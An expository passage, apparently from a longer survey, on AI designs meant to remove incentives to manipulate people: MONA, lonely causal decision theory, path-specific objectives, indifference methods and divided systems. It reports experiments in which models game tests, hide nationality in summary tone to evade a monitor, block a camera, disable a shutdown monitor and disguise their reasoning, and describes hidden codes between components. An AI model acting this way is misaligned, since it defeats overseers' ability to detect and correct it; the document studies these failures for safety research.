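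A system trained this way can outperform its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the reward an expert could expect to collect after the step, MONA does at least as well as the expert. It can compare all the available steps by the reward the expert could expect after each, whereas an imitator only copies the expert's choice. If the approval reflects perfect play after the step, MONA finds the best possible strategy.

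The overseer's foresight also limits what MONA can find. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol after a move that experts first took for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would be very unlikely to find such a move, because no human overseer would have approved it. In Go, missing such moves has no benefit, since the rules define winning exactly. For a transit network, a step that nobody understands may be brilliant, or it may exploit a flaw in how the council judges networks.

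### What the experiments found

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

The programming task closely resembles the survey example. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program, which it had to run against those tests. Another model scored whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. Under ordinary training, Gemini learned to write trivial tests. Asked for a program that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA model's program sorted the list. The ordinarily trained model earned a higher measured reward than the MONA model but did worse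 on good tests that the researchers had held back.

In the second task, the same kind of model summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers designed the synthetic data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while comparing income with expenses gave the right answer in 70% of cases. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

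Ordinary training raised the model's score above that ceiling without alerting the monitor. The model had learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, its score fell sharply. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality did not affect its score.

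The monitor may have contributed little to the concealment. The researchers once accidentally reversed the sign of its penalty, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the model still hid the information in the tone. They suspect the model tended to avoid mentioning nationality even before training. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that rewards from the second step can affect what a model learns to do in the first than it is that monitoring teaches a model to hide things.

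The third setting was a small grid in which an agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 per move. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. An agent could block the camera with one box and then push in both, which the designers did not want. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to do this, while one-step agents with good approval pushed in a single box. MONA also retrained an agent that had always blocked the camera at first. But the approval came from a program that already encoded the intended behaviour, an advantage no council has. When the researchers made the approval less accurate by adding random noise, one-step agents failed more often. Agents that looked a few steps further ahead performed well again without blocking the camera, even with a lot of noise.

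These results show that the mechanism works when a trick takes at least two steps, but they reveal little about how often such tricks arise. The researchers built each setting to contain one, and the two language-model tasks lasted only two steps. They also told the programming model that it was a bad programmer, so it would have something left to learn. A fourth setting, in which two bidders could collude across a series of auctions, was inconclusive because ordinary training never settled on collusion.

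Planning further ahead does not always make an agent more dangerous or earn it more reward. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small decision problem in which a one-step agent earns 91 points and a two-step agent earns −91. A myopic agent can also carry out the first half of a trick by chance. Farquhar and colleagues therefore claim only that training with MONA no longer rewards a system for setting up such tricks, not that it rules them out. In 2025, they advised against using MONA for the systems of that time, whose tricks developers could usually spot and correct.

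### Where the approval comes from

The overseer must not base the approval on what the action actually leads to, because the approval would then bring back the later rewards that MONA excludes. Farquhar and colleagues showed this in the loan task. They had a fixed copy of the model finish each application and used its score as the approval. The trained model soon learned to write summaries whose tone steered the copy towards the right answer, and nationality influenced the decisions again.

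They list six ways to produce the approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

| How the overseer judges a step | Which tricks can still earn approval |
|---|---|
| Predicts how it would help the overseer finish the task | Those that make the step look useful to the overseer |
| Predicts how it would help if the system carried on | Those that make the step look useful for the system's later work |
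| Asks a better predictor, such as a prediction market | Those the predictor foresees but does not report |
| Finishes the task in a simulation and looks at the result | Those the overseer completes without noticing |
| Lets the system finish in a simulation | Those that work in the simulation |
| Lets the system finish in reality | All of them, as in ordinary training |

The prediction market poses a surprising risk. Suppose the council opens a market on how well each proposed survey will serve the city, and settles the bets by the rating the finished network receives. Traders who notice that a biased survey will lead to a high rating will bet on that survey, and the council will see only its favourable price.

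In practice, a reward model would probably supply most of the approval. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the difference between ordinary training and MONA in the grid world, then added several kinds of learned approval to start exploring the range in the table. How well learned approval works in realistic tasks is still unknown.

### When the future gets back in

Setting the discount factor γ to zero does not guarantee that a system will behave myopically. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* with a simple game that a program plays against its own past choices. In each round, it can cooperate or defect. Defecting adds 0.5 to the current round's reward but subtracts 1 from the next round's. A program that maximizes only the current round's reward should therefore always defect, and cooperation is a sign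 that it has begun to give up current reward for future reward.

A basic learning method with γ = 0 behaved as expected. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Large populations often learned to cooperate. Each learner still updated on the current reward alone, but those that had cooperated earlier were receiving the benefit, so they scored higher and survived.

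Even a single learner could fail. Krueger and colleagues ran Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from past rewards, five times with γ = 0. In three runs, the program cooperated 80 to 90% of the time. It usually repeated its last action, so it mostly recorded the reward for cooperating after it had cooperated, and the reward for defecting after it had defected. Its estimates therefore credited cooperation with benefits that came from cooperating in the previous round.

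Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site to study the effect on people. Readers became more interested in whatever topic the site put at the top, and those who disliked the top article visited less often. The recommender's score depended only on predicting clicks, which is easier when readers are alike. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests and the mix of readers faster. Above 60% accuracy, it caused more change than the ordinary recommender did at the same accuracy. Because the researchers wrote these reactions into the simulation, the results cannot show how much real readers would change.

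They also tried moving learners between copies of the environment, so that no learner stayed to benefit from its own investment. This nearly eliminated the problem in the simple tests but did not work well on the news site.

Developers do something similar to population-based training whenever they choose between systems by their long-term results. Suppose a company trains twenty one-step planners and keeps the one whose networks the council has rated highest over three years. If one planner happens to make the council easier to please, the company may select it for that reason. Kumar and Garrabrant warned about this kind of outer-loop optimisation. A developer who wants the benefit of MONA therefore has to exclude long-term ratings both during training and when choosing between finished systems.

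A myopic agent may also reason its way to acting as if it cared about the future. Hubinger and his co-author imagine a button that gives an agent 1 point now and takes 10 from its successor in the next round. A myopic agent should press it. But if the agent expects its predecessor to have reasoned exactly as it does, it may conclude that if it holds back, its predecessor did too, which leaves it 9 points better off than if both had pressed. Uncertainty about which round it is in can have the same effect. If the button instead takes 10 points from every agent after round 1,000, an agent that thinks it has more than a 10% chance of being one of them will not press it.

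They conclude that myopic training does not necessarily produce myopic thinking. One response is to change how the system reasons about other agents. Under lonely causal decision theory, for example, the system assumes that its actions cannot influence them.

### A sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, enforce a short horizon through physical confinement as well as training. Their design, BoMAI ("boxed myopic artificial intelligence"), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and BoMAI gets zero reward for all the remaining steps. Otherwise, the episode ends at a time limit.

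BoMAI maximises its total reward for the current episode. Those rewards are final before the operator can affect anything outside the room, so BoMAI gains nothing from power in the outside world. But it can plan over many steps inside the room. It could spend the first hour winning the operator's trust and the second exploiting it, a strategy MONA would not reward.

BoMAI also has to learn that the outside world is irrelevant to its reward. It might instead come to believe that what counts is the number stored in the computer's memory, and trick the operator into having somebody alter that number later. To prevent this, Cohen and colleagues give each possible model of the world an initial weight proportional to

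β^ℓ

where ℓ is the amount of memory the model uses during an episode and β is between 0 and 1. If β is 0.5, ten extra memory cells reduce a model's weight by a factor of 1,024. Tracking events outside the room should take extra memory, so BoMAI should come to prefer models in which the outside world stands still until the door opens.

Cohen and colleagues prove that, as β approaches zero, the chance that BoMAI eventually settles permanently on models that give it no reason to influence the outside world approaches one. The proof assumes that accurate models of the dangerous kind need more memory. Their evidence for this, which they call preliminary, is a small comparison of game-playing programs in which those for larger environments tended to use more memory. The guarantee applies only in the long run, and they have only informal arguments about how BoMAI would behave before then. Nobody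 could run the algorithm, because it has to consider a vast number of models of the entire world.

The room itself seems more practical, though eccentric. The operator sits in a glass box inside two concrete shells separated by near-vacuums. If air leaks in, the apparatus erases the computer's memory and blows itself up. Cohen and colleagues consider this much less risky for the operator than working as a coal miner or an astronaut.

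"Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence" acknowledges that BoMAI would try to give convincing answers, correct or not. It doesn't treat this as an existential danger, since operators who discover a bad answer can learn from it and ask for arguments against the next one. That is reasonable for a mathematical argument or a research proposal. But if the operator leaves the room with a convincing design for an unsafe tunnel and the city builds it, the tunnel may collapse even though BoMAI had no interest in the outside world.

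### How much fits into one step

One way to limit deception within a step is to make the steps smaller. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest step that people can evaluate accurately, as long as no single step could do unacceptable harm. If the planner writes a complete 1,000-page proposal in one step, it can include both the biased survey and the network the survey favours, and MONA offers no protection. If each step is one page, the council can examine it properly but has to make a thousand judgements. Even then, the planner can mislead in a single step. In the programming task, for example, the model could have written a program that recognised the tests and returned the expected answers, without any earlier preparation. How much harm one message can do depends on how persuasive it is, which researchers have begun to explore in experiments on systems trained on user feedback.

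Hiding part of the system's work from the overseer makes that work harder to judge. Hubinger and his co-author describe an AI that plans to write a novel full of pro-AI propaganda. An overseer who reads the novel may be won over and approve it, but one who doesn't read it cannot predict its effect on other readers. The overseer could reject everything that is hard to explain, but the system would then be much less useful.

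One-step training also doesn't make the audit independent, because the planner still optimises for the council's approval. It does protect the council's judgement at later meetings. Suppose that in the earlier audit example, a year of preparation would raise the share of bad designs that look good from 20% to 60%. Then 540 bad designs would pass alongside the 90 good ones, and only 14% of approved designs would be good, instead of a third. One-step training removes the reward for that year of preparation, though the planner can still exploit weaknesses the council already has.

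The system's model of people may be as detailed as in any unrestricted design. A planner that simulates council members closely enough to risk mind crime creates the same risk whether it predicts one vote or ten. MONA may even give the system more information about people, because it relies on them to judge each step. Shah had conceded to Garrabrant that feedback on process reveals more about a system's trainers than feedback on results does. If another developer later retrained the planner on long-term ratings, it would start with a detailed model of the council's preferences.

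## Models in which the system cannot influence people

One-step training such as MONA still leaves a planner with an incentive to sway the council's judgement of its current proposal. To remove that incentive too, some designers let the system model people in any amount of detail, but make it choose as though its actions had no effect on what people think, want or decide. An AI transit planner built this way might have a model of one council member that includes her weakness for praise. When it compares a flattering proposal with a plain one, it assumes that she will vote the same way on both, so it gains nothing from the flattery.

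The planner keeps its knowledge of people, and its actions still influence them. Designers change only how it calculates which action to choose, so they need an exact way to specify which effects count.

### Diagrams of what affects what

In a causal influence diagram, designers can leave out an effect by erasing its arrow. Suppose the planner runs the city's travel app and earns a point for every extra tram trip. What it publishes can lead to trips in two ways:

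- publication → what residents know about the trams → trips
- publication → how residents feel about driving → trips

A planner has an instrumental control incentive over something when it has a reason to influence that thing as a means to more utility. As in Farquhar and colleagues' analysis of MONA, the planner can have such an incentive only over things on these chains. Even then it may have none, because the effects along a chain may be too small to matter.

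With some invented numbers, the planner's choice looks like this:

| Publication | Trips gained by informing people | Trips gained by changing their feelings | All trips | Trips that count if the second chain is cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better route maps | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Campaign that shames drivers | 30 | 200 | 230 | 30 |

An ordinary planner runs the campaign. If its designers erase the arrow from publications to feelings in its planning model, the planner publishes the maps. The campaign would still bring in 230 trips, but the planner no longer counts 200 of them.

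### Lonely causal decision theory

Hubinger and Adam Shimi proposed the broadest cut in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (2021). Causal decision theory tells an agent to choose the action whose effects it expects to be best. In lonely causal decision theory (LCDT), the agent first removes the last arrow in its causal model on every path from its decision to another agent's decision. It treats its own future decisions as another agent's. If the planner praises the council member in a report, it still expects the report to reach her desk and her to read it. It removes only the arrow from what she reads to how she votes.

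The planner still needs a probability for her vote, which it gets from a fixed guess about its own behaviour. Suppose it starts with a 20% chance that it will write the praise, and knows that she votes yes 90% of the time if praised and 40% of the time otherwise. It then uses

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5

as the chance of a yes vote, whatever it actually writes. The arrow is missing only while the planner decides. When it learns from experience, it can record quite accurately that praise works.

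Hubinger and Shimi compared the two theories on a set of small decision problems:

| Problem | Causal decision theory | Lonely version |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate a person once | Picks the person's likelier action | Does the same |
| Imitate a person repeatedly, when early failures make the last round easy | Fails on purpose until the last round | Imitates in every round |
| Earn approval that a program calculates | Gives the approved answer | Does the same |
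| Earn approval that a person gives | Gives the approved answer | Is indifferent between all answers |
| Misbehave for a small gain under supervision or a larger one later | Sometimes waits | Misbehaves at once |

Simple imitation causes no trouble because the system only has to predict the person. If she chooses one action 25% of the time and another 75% of the time, the system picks the second and is right 75% of the time.

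In the repeated version, the person copies the system's answer in the last round if the system got every earlier round wrong, and otherwise answers at random. If there are nine early rounds worth 1 point each and a last round worth 100, honest imitation earns 9 + 50 = 59 points on average, while failing the early rounds on purpose earns 100. An agent that follows causal decision theory would therefore fail them. A lonely agent assumes that its early answers cannot affect what the person does in the last round, so it has no reason to fail on purpose.

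Hubinger and Shimi are trying to prevent deception, not to make the agent good. They want an agent that would behave badly later to behave badly in training too, so that developers can see the fault and correct it. An agent that waits until after training to misbehave is dangerous because developers don't get that chance.

### What the cut costs

The theory fails badly when a task depends on human approval. The lonely planner models the council's verdict as independent of what it submits, so it rates a blank page as highly as a finished network. Hubinger and Shimi admit that such an agent cannot even ask somebody to open a door, because it predicts that the request will have no effect.

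The problem goes further for a transit planner, because commuters are also agents who decide whether to take the tram. A planner that cannot expect its timetable to affect their decisions will predict the same number of passengers for a tram every four minutes as for one every four hours. It could still optimise tunnels and signals, but not much else.

Joe Collman, a commenter on the post, argued that this problem is widespread because nearly every action changes what somebody else can do. For example, if an agent burns somebody's kite, it must not change its prediction of what the person will do, so it may be 99% certain that the kite no longer exists and 80% certain that the person is still flying it. A lonely agent therefore seems to need either contradictory beliefs about the world or the belief that it never achieves anything. Hubinger accepted the contradiction, arguing that it appears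 only when the agent makes a decision and never affects learning.

Koen Holtman, a systems engineer who had worked on similar designs, thought that a model in which the system cannot influence people would still produce an answer, though perhaps a strange one. In his example, the person keeps miming with an invisible kite. Similarly, a planner might demolish a station and predict that passengers will still board there the next morning. This would be a serious problem in transport planning, but it may not matter for other tasks.

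Collman also pointed out that the agent would accept any amount of harm that reaches it only through people's reactions, in exchange for a tiny gain elsewhere. Hubinger replied that developers would notice this in training. That reply is reasonable for a fault that appears often, but less so for one that appears only in rare situations.

Hubinger and Shimi would mainly use lonely agents as simulators. The agent would predict the answer of some trustworthy process, such as the hierarchy of simulated people that Garrabrant imagined running on Jupiter, and give that answer. This requires no influence over anybody. But a good simulation of people may itself contain agents, and a lonely system would misjudge any adjustment that works through them. Hubinger called this a real concern. He hoped a system could simulate agents without creating any, but granted that this might be impossible to do efficiently.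 The proposal also makes mind crime more of a worry, because it relies on very good models of imaginary people to remove the reason to manipulate real ones.

Although the theory is called "myopic", it allows long-term plans. A lonely planner can start a tunnel that takes thirty years, as long as no other agent's decision lies between the digging and the benefit. It starts digging if its fixed guess about itself is that it will continue the work later, but not if the guess is that it will never act again.

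### Protecting only what is delicate

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposed a more selective restriction. Designers first decide which parts of the world are delicate, meaning hard to write a reward for and easily harmed by deliberate action. Political beliefs are an example, because there may be no defensible way to rank them in a reward. The law can also give designers a reason to treat something as delicate. If deliberately moving a share price is illegal, a trading system should have no incentive to move it.

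The system then judges each action in an altered model of the world. Ordinary training looks for the action *a* that maximises

U(a, Z_a)

where U is the expected utility and Z_a is the state of the delicate part after action *a*. With a path-specific objective, the system instead maximises

U(a, Z_ā)

where Z_ā is the state the delicate part would have reached if the system had taken some default action ā. Everything else responds to *a* as usual. The transit planner could therefore take account of how commuters respond to a timetable while assuming that their political opinions develop as they would have without it.

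Designers can estimate the delicate state by simulating a default policy they trust, applying a rule for how the state usually changes, or freezing it at its present value. They cannot generally measure the result by experiment over more than one step, because nobody can observe a world in which the planner's advertising has attracted passengers but their opinions have developed as though the planner had never advertised. The method therefore needs a simulator or further assumptions.

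Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with an agent whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person stands on the short path beside a river, and the agent can knock them into the water.

| Action | If the person is on the path | If the person is in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | 1 point | 1 point |
| Take the short way | Blocked | 10 points |
| Barge | The person falls in; 0 points | No further use |

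An ordinary agent barges the person aside, takes the short way and earns 10 points. Farquhar and colleagues treated the person's position as delicate and froze it in the altered model. Barging doesn't clear the short way in that model, so the agent takes the long way and earns 1 point. Designers could have subtracted 11 points for barging in this case, but the method is meant for cases where nobody knows what penalty to set.

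The agent still responds if the person ends up in the river for some other reason. When it acted at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes barged by accident and then deliberately took the short route. Its average score was 1.43, or 0.9 with the penalty for barging, while the ordinary agent would get −1 with the penalty. Farquhar and colleagues think designers often want this flexibility. The same flexibility means a planner with no incentive to discredit the buses would still take full advantage of a bus scandal.

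They also tested the method on a simulated news site built by Krueger and colleagues, with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Twenty recommenders ran in parallel for 2,000 steps, and every ten steps, copies of the best replaced the worst. The researchers treated readers' interests as delicate, but not their loyalty to the site, because they saw nothing wrong with earning loyalty through good service. When choosing which recommenders to copy, they scored each one as though its recommendations had not affected readers' interests.

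Over 100 runs, all three ways of estimating the delicate state reduced the drift in readers' interests but did not stop it. The recommenders remained about as accurate, loyalty changed at about the same rate, and training took less than 15% longer. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift, because the simulated readers became more interested in whatever they saw. An accurate recommender caused more because it kept showing them the same topics. Krueger and colleagues' remedy of moving learners between sites slowed the drift early on, but it made the recommenders more accurate and eventually led to more drift than no remedy.

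Human approval remains difficult to use as an objective. If the council's opinion is delicate and the planner's utility is that opinion, the planner gains nothing from a better network, just as a lonely agent would not. Designers can avoid this by freezing a model of what the council wants today and scoring designs with it. The planner then has no reason to change the real council's mind. However, the frozen model shares the council's blind spots, so the audit is no more independent than before, and the city is still exposed to mistakes in the council's existing opinions.

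### Altering the world or the reward

Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a broader family of such designs. The system plans in a deliberately inaccurate model of the world, then carries out the chosen action in the real world. For a stop button, the designers leave the button's effect out of the model. Even if the planner foresees that someone will press the button, it expects to keep working, so it has no direct reason to guard it. Holtman classes lonely causal decision theory as a counterfactual planner that cuts the last arrow before a human decision, whereas a counterfactual oracle cuts the first.

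The system may still have an indirect reason to seize its stop button. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* gives the example of a system whose goal is to make paperclips and which considers threatening people until they help. If it expects the threat to work better once people cannot reach the button, it would seize the button even though it assigns no importance to being stopped. Holtman therefore adds other safeguards, including one that halts the system if it expects to do suspiciously well at its goal.

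Stuart Armstrong, who co-designed the oracles, also developed indifference methods, which leave the system's picture of the world accurate and change its reward instead. Suppose the planner expects a score of 10 if the council lets it continue and 2 if the council gives it a new goal. Its designers add 8 to its score in the second case. The planner then gains nothing by preventing the change or provoking it, and it has no reason to keep the council's switch working.

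The most relevant recent experiment, Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), belongs to this branch. It gives an AI the option of refusing updates to its goal without penalty, then rewards each action as though the AI had refused, with a small bonus for accepting. Suppose going straight to a target earns 10 points if the AI refuses to shut down on the way, and a detour to disable the shutdown signal earns 9. Under the new reward, going straight there and accepting shutdown earns slightly more than 10, so it becomes the best choice.

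Hudson tried this on three language models with programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating. The models knew that a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. When they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time, but this fell to 1% when the prompt gave them the transformed goal. Attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to 0.1%. The transformed goal did not make the models more honest about the task itself. They still cheated in about 92% of cases, and the monitor recognised almost all of the cheating whichever prompt they received.

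This is encouraging evidence about a system's influence over whether people can stop or correct it, but it provides little evidence about influence on what users believe or want. Nobody seems to have tested lonely causal decision theory or path-specific objectives on today's language models. *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) uses causal influence diagrams with such models, but for nearly the opposite purpose. The agents draw a diagram before they act so that they give more weight to the consequences of their actions.

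### Controlling the outcome without touching the choice

A commenter on Hubinger and Shimi's post found a way around the guarantee. Suppose somebody is about to press button A or button B. A lonely agent predicts that she will press B but wants what A does, so it swaps the wires. This changes what her decision leads to without influencing the decision itself, and no agent's choice lies on the path from the wiring to the result.

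The gain from the swap depends on how well the agent can predict her. Let the agent's preferred result be worth 10 and the other result 0, and let p be the probability that she presses B. The agent's expected score is 10(1 − p) without the swap and 10p with it. The swap therefore raises the expected score from 1 to 9 if p is 0.9, but makes no difference if p is 0.5. An accurate human model gives the agent control over the outcome, even though the model assumes that the agent has no influence on people.

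The transit planner could do the same with the annexes to a proposal. If it expects the council to approve network B, it can move the network it prefers into the annex labelled B. The members then vote for B, as they would have anyway, but approve a network they did not want.

Shimi replied that the agent would not try to hide the swap, because it doesn't think being discovered could change anyone's behaviour, so developers would probably see it in training. The commenter mostly agreed, but noted that if developers remove every trick they notice, only the ones they miss will survive. The developers' corrections could therefore favour well-concealed tricks even though the agent isn't trying to conceal anything. This is the same outer-loop optimisation that Kumar and Garrabrant worried about.

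A path-specific objective has the same gap if designers list only the council's opinions as delicate. They could add the annexes, the voting machine, the minutes and the instructions to the builders, but the list would have to cover everything that connects a decision to its result, and the planner might find a connection they had missed. For a vote on a published network, it would probably be simpler to check independently that the builders received what the council approved.

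### A person drawn as a mechanism

Lonely causal decision theory also depends on the system recognising people as agents. It removes the arrows that lead to an agent's decision, so somebody or something has to mark which parts of the model are agents. Hubinger and Shimi acknowledge that if the system represents a person as a set of mechanical parts, none of which is an agent, it will be willing to deceive her.

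That creates a conflict with coarse models of people, which are also meant to prevent manipulation but can stop this restriction from working. Suppose designers permit only simple human models, and the planner represents the council as a single number, the share of members in favour, which rises by three percentage points with each compliment up to some limit. This model looks more like a thermostat than a person, so the planner might not mark it as an agent. In that case it removes no arrow and keeps complimenting members until the number stops rising.

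If their list of approved models is short, designers can fix this by marking every model on it as an agent themselves. Models that nobody recognised as human models, such as the one that predicts crowding on platforms, are harder to handle. Holtman noted that one node in a learned model might contain the vases, the conveyor belts and the people, so designers would have to separate out the people first. He still thought that imperfect marking would suppress some kinds of manipulation.

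Hubinger and Shimi hope that systems trained on human writing will learn the concept of an agent by themselves. They also suggest teaching a system to copy the human habit of seeing agents everywhere, so that it errs on the side of caution. But the system becomes less useful each time it mistakes something for an agent. For example, a planner that regards the signalling software as an agent will conclude that it cannot control the signals.

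Path-specific objectives don't require a definition of an agent. Designers name the delicate variables directly, so the council's share of support can be one of them even if the planner represents it crudely. Designers still have to separate the delicate variables from the others correctly. On the simulated news site, interests and loyalty were separate because the researchers programmed them that way. Real readers who grow loyal to a news site may well change their interests too, so a system that is free to build loyalty could change both.

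### Influence without an incentive

Even a perfect cut removes only the system's reason to influence people, so its actions can still influence them. In the travel app example, suppose the campaign that shames drivers gains 120 trips through the information it gives, while the maps gain 100. The planner chooses the campaign without counting any change in feelings, but residents end up just as ashamed of their cars as if it had chosen it to shame them.

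Farquhar, Carey and Everitt therefore add a third condition. A delicate part of the world must be stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare a stable part to a puzzle box, which opens easily if you press the right spots but stays shut if you fumble with it or use it as a mallet. Political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already live with influences from many directions. But if the articles a reader finds most interesting also happen to radicalise them, a recommender can radicalise the reader without having any incentive to do so. The researchers know of no general way to prove that something is stable.

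Many existing recommenders do not model their influence on people. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) studies algorithms that treat a user's tastes as fixed, although their recommendations gradually change those tastes as an unplanned side effect. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) shows in a mathematical model that maximising clicks alone can shift users' preferences towards harmful content, even if the system never recommends any. The paper proposes recommenders that take their effect on users into account.

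A system that ignores its effect on people has no incentive to exploit them, but it also cannot detect that it is about to harm them. Predicting that effect would let it avoid the harm, but could also let it manipulate people if its objective were slightly wrong. Which design is safer depends on the people and the task. A badly designed timetable probably would not change commuters' views on trams much. A lonely teenager who talks to a chatbot every night is much more easily influenced, and a designer would be unwise to assume that the chatbot will not harm them just because it has no incentive to exploit them.

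Experiments on language models suggest that incentives explain only part of their behaviour towards people. *CogManip* (2026) collected 4,000 dialogues in which two models were given either instructions to respect the user's autonomy or a goal such as making the user more dependent. When given the goal of steering the user, DeepSeek-V3.2 turned to emotional tactics that weaken resistance. The study also calls for more attention to manipulation that appears without such instructions, which a designer could not remove by deleting a goal.

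The effect of an incentive also depends on how it is introduced. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026), models responded to incentives built into the structure of a bargaining or committee task, but their behaviour hardly changed in four other tasks, where the prompt only restated or emphasised a goal they already had. Telling a model in a prompt that it gains nothing from influencing people may therefore have much less effect than a path-specific objective in training, although Hudson's results show that a prompt can sometimes work very well.

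## Confining the human model to a separate component

A planner that disregards its effect on people still contains a lot of information about them, and a bug or later training could cause it to use that information for another purpose. A divided system keeps the information out of the component that plans, called the solver, which does the engineering and never receives data about people. A separate human model infers what people want. The two communicate only through a channel that the designers have defined, such as a form with fixed fields.

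For the transit system, the human model might read residents' letters and survey answers, then enter on the form that every home must be within 800 metres of a station with lifts. The solver, trained only on data about soil, tunnels and trains, would design the network.

### Why divide the system

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2018) urged researchers to base their picture of advanced AI on the many different systems that already existed. He expected general ability to come from a large collection of systems that each do a limited job, which he called comprehensive AI services. Drexler later noted that OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2 a month after his full report on the idea. Before long, a single language model could do many of those jobs.

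In Drexler's later open agency model, some AI models draft a variety of plans, others criticise them and help to select one, and others carry it out in small steps with a budget and a schedule. He thinks this suits work such as building a factory, which already needs many skills and outside checks, better than driving a car. He also warns that "division of labor does not imply division of competence", because the same very capable model could fill every role. Open agency therefore confines the human model only if designers also withhold knowledge of people from the solver.

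If the human model and the solver stay separate, a deception requires both. The human model may contain the fact that one council member never reads appendices, but it can't design a tunnel with a flaw that only an appendix reveals. The solver could design the tunnel, but it lacks the information about where to hide the flaw. Separation also leaves inspectors with less to examine. Garrabrant wanted to ban thoughts about people because overseers could then treat any such thought as a warning sign, and they can still do so in the solver. Inspectors need to work out the purpose of knowledge about people only in the human model.

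Critics of such divisions expect the parts to be too limited to achieve anything important, unless one is so capable that it is as hard to control as an undivided AI. This is a serious objection to relying only on the solver's ignorance, since a very capable solver with bad goals could still be dangerous. The whole system can also be bad even if each part is good. One reader of Drexler's post, *The Open Agency Model*, compared the design to harmful corporations made up of good people.

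Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI would put knowledge about people into a component with no goals of its own. He and his colleagues propose the design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), both as an alternative to AI agents and as a guardrail for agents that others build. Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop it. The researcher known as davidad outlined a related plan in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, but has since replaced it with a research programme called Safeguarded AI.

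A guardrail with no goals should have no reason of its own to mislead anyone, but the agent whose plans it checks can still search for its mistakes. Suppose the guardrail wrongly passes one harmful plan in a thousand. If its mistakes are independent, an agent that submits a thousand different harmful plans has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Designers would have to stop the agent after a few refusals.

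### What crosses the channel

How well the division protects people depends on when the system uses the human model. The model can translate a request before the solver starts, score designs after the solver finishes, or train the solver by scoring its attempts.

| Arrangement | From the human model to the solver | From the solver to the human model | What the solver can learn about people |
|---|---|---|---|
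| Translation | A specification | Nothing | Whatever the specification reveals |
| Scoring | Nothing | Finished designs | Nothing |
| Training | A score for every attempt | Every attempt | In the end, perhaps everything the scores depend on |

Translation passes little information about people to the solver if the form is short. A form with 20 fields and 1,000 possible entries in each can carry just under 200 bits. The drawback is that neither component has all the information the task requires. The solver has no information about why people want lifts, so it may choose ones too narrow for a wheelchair, while the human model covers wheelchairs but may not account for lifts coming in different widths. If the human model inspects the design and sends a corrected form, information flows in both directions, and each correction can give the solver up to 200 bits more about people.

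In the scoring arrangement, the solver produces several designs and the human model forwards one of them to the council. The solver gets no feedback, so it learns nothing about people. It also never gets better at producing designs people want, which makes scoring inefficient if good designs are rare.

Developers today use reward models for training, which changes the solver's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, after every score. If the human model scores 100,000 designs on a scale with 256 steps, the scores can carry up to 800,000 bits, or 100,000 characters of text. The solver then has a human model, even though the two components may still run on separate computers.

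### Non-interference

Computer security has an exact test of whether a separation is real. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced it in 1982 for computers that handle secrets, and called it non-interference. A system passes if users without clearance would see exactly the same outputs whatever the secrets were. In a divided planner, facts about people take the place of the secrets:

S(x, h) = S(x, h′)

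where S is the solver's design, x is the engineering data, and h and h′ are any two sets of facts about people.

Strict non-interference would make the human model useless, because the solver would design the same network for any population. Designers have to allow one exception, the specification. If g(h) is the specification that the human model derives from the facts h, the requirement becomes:

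S(x, h) = S(x, h′) whenever g(h) = g(h′)

To test whether the form is the human model's only influence on the solver, engineers could replace the council's records with those of an invented council that has different weaknesses but needs the same network. If the human model fills in the form the same way both times, the solver should return the same design, including the captions on the drawings. A solver that uses random numbers must receive the same ones in both runs. The requirement also covers how the solver was developed, so a solver trained on the human model's scores fails it.

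The exception can let through information it was not meant to allow. A form might accept either "a train every four minutes" or "fifteen trains an hour". These mean the same thing, so the choice between them can carry one bit of other information. Ten such choices can carry any of 1,024 messages. If the designers reward both components whenever the council approves a network, the components could develop a code in which "fifteen trains an hour" means that the chair likes glass roofs. In the MONA experiments, a language model did something similar when it encoded loan applicants' nationality in the tone of its summaries. Designers can prevent much of this by allowing only one way to write each requirement and by never rewarding the two components for a joint result.

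### How an ignorant solver can still spoil the audit

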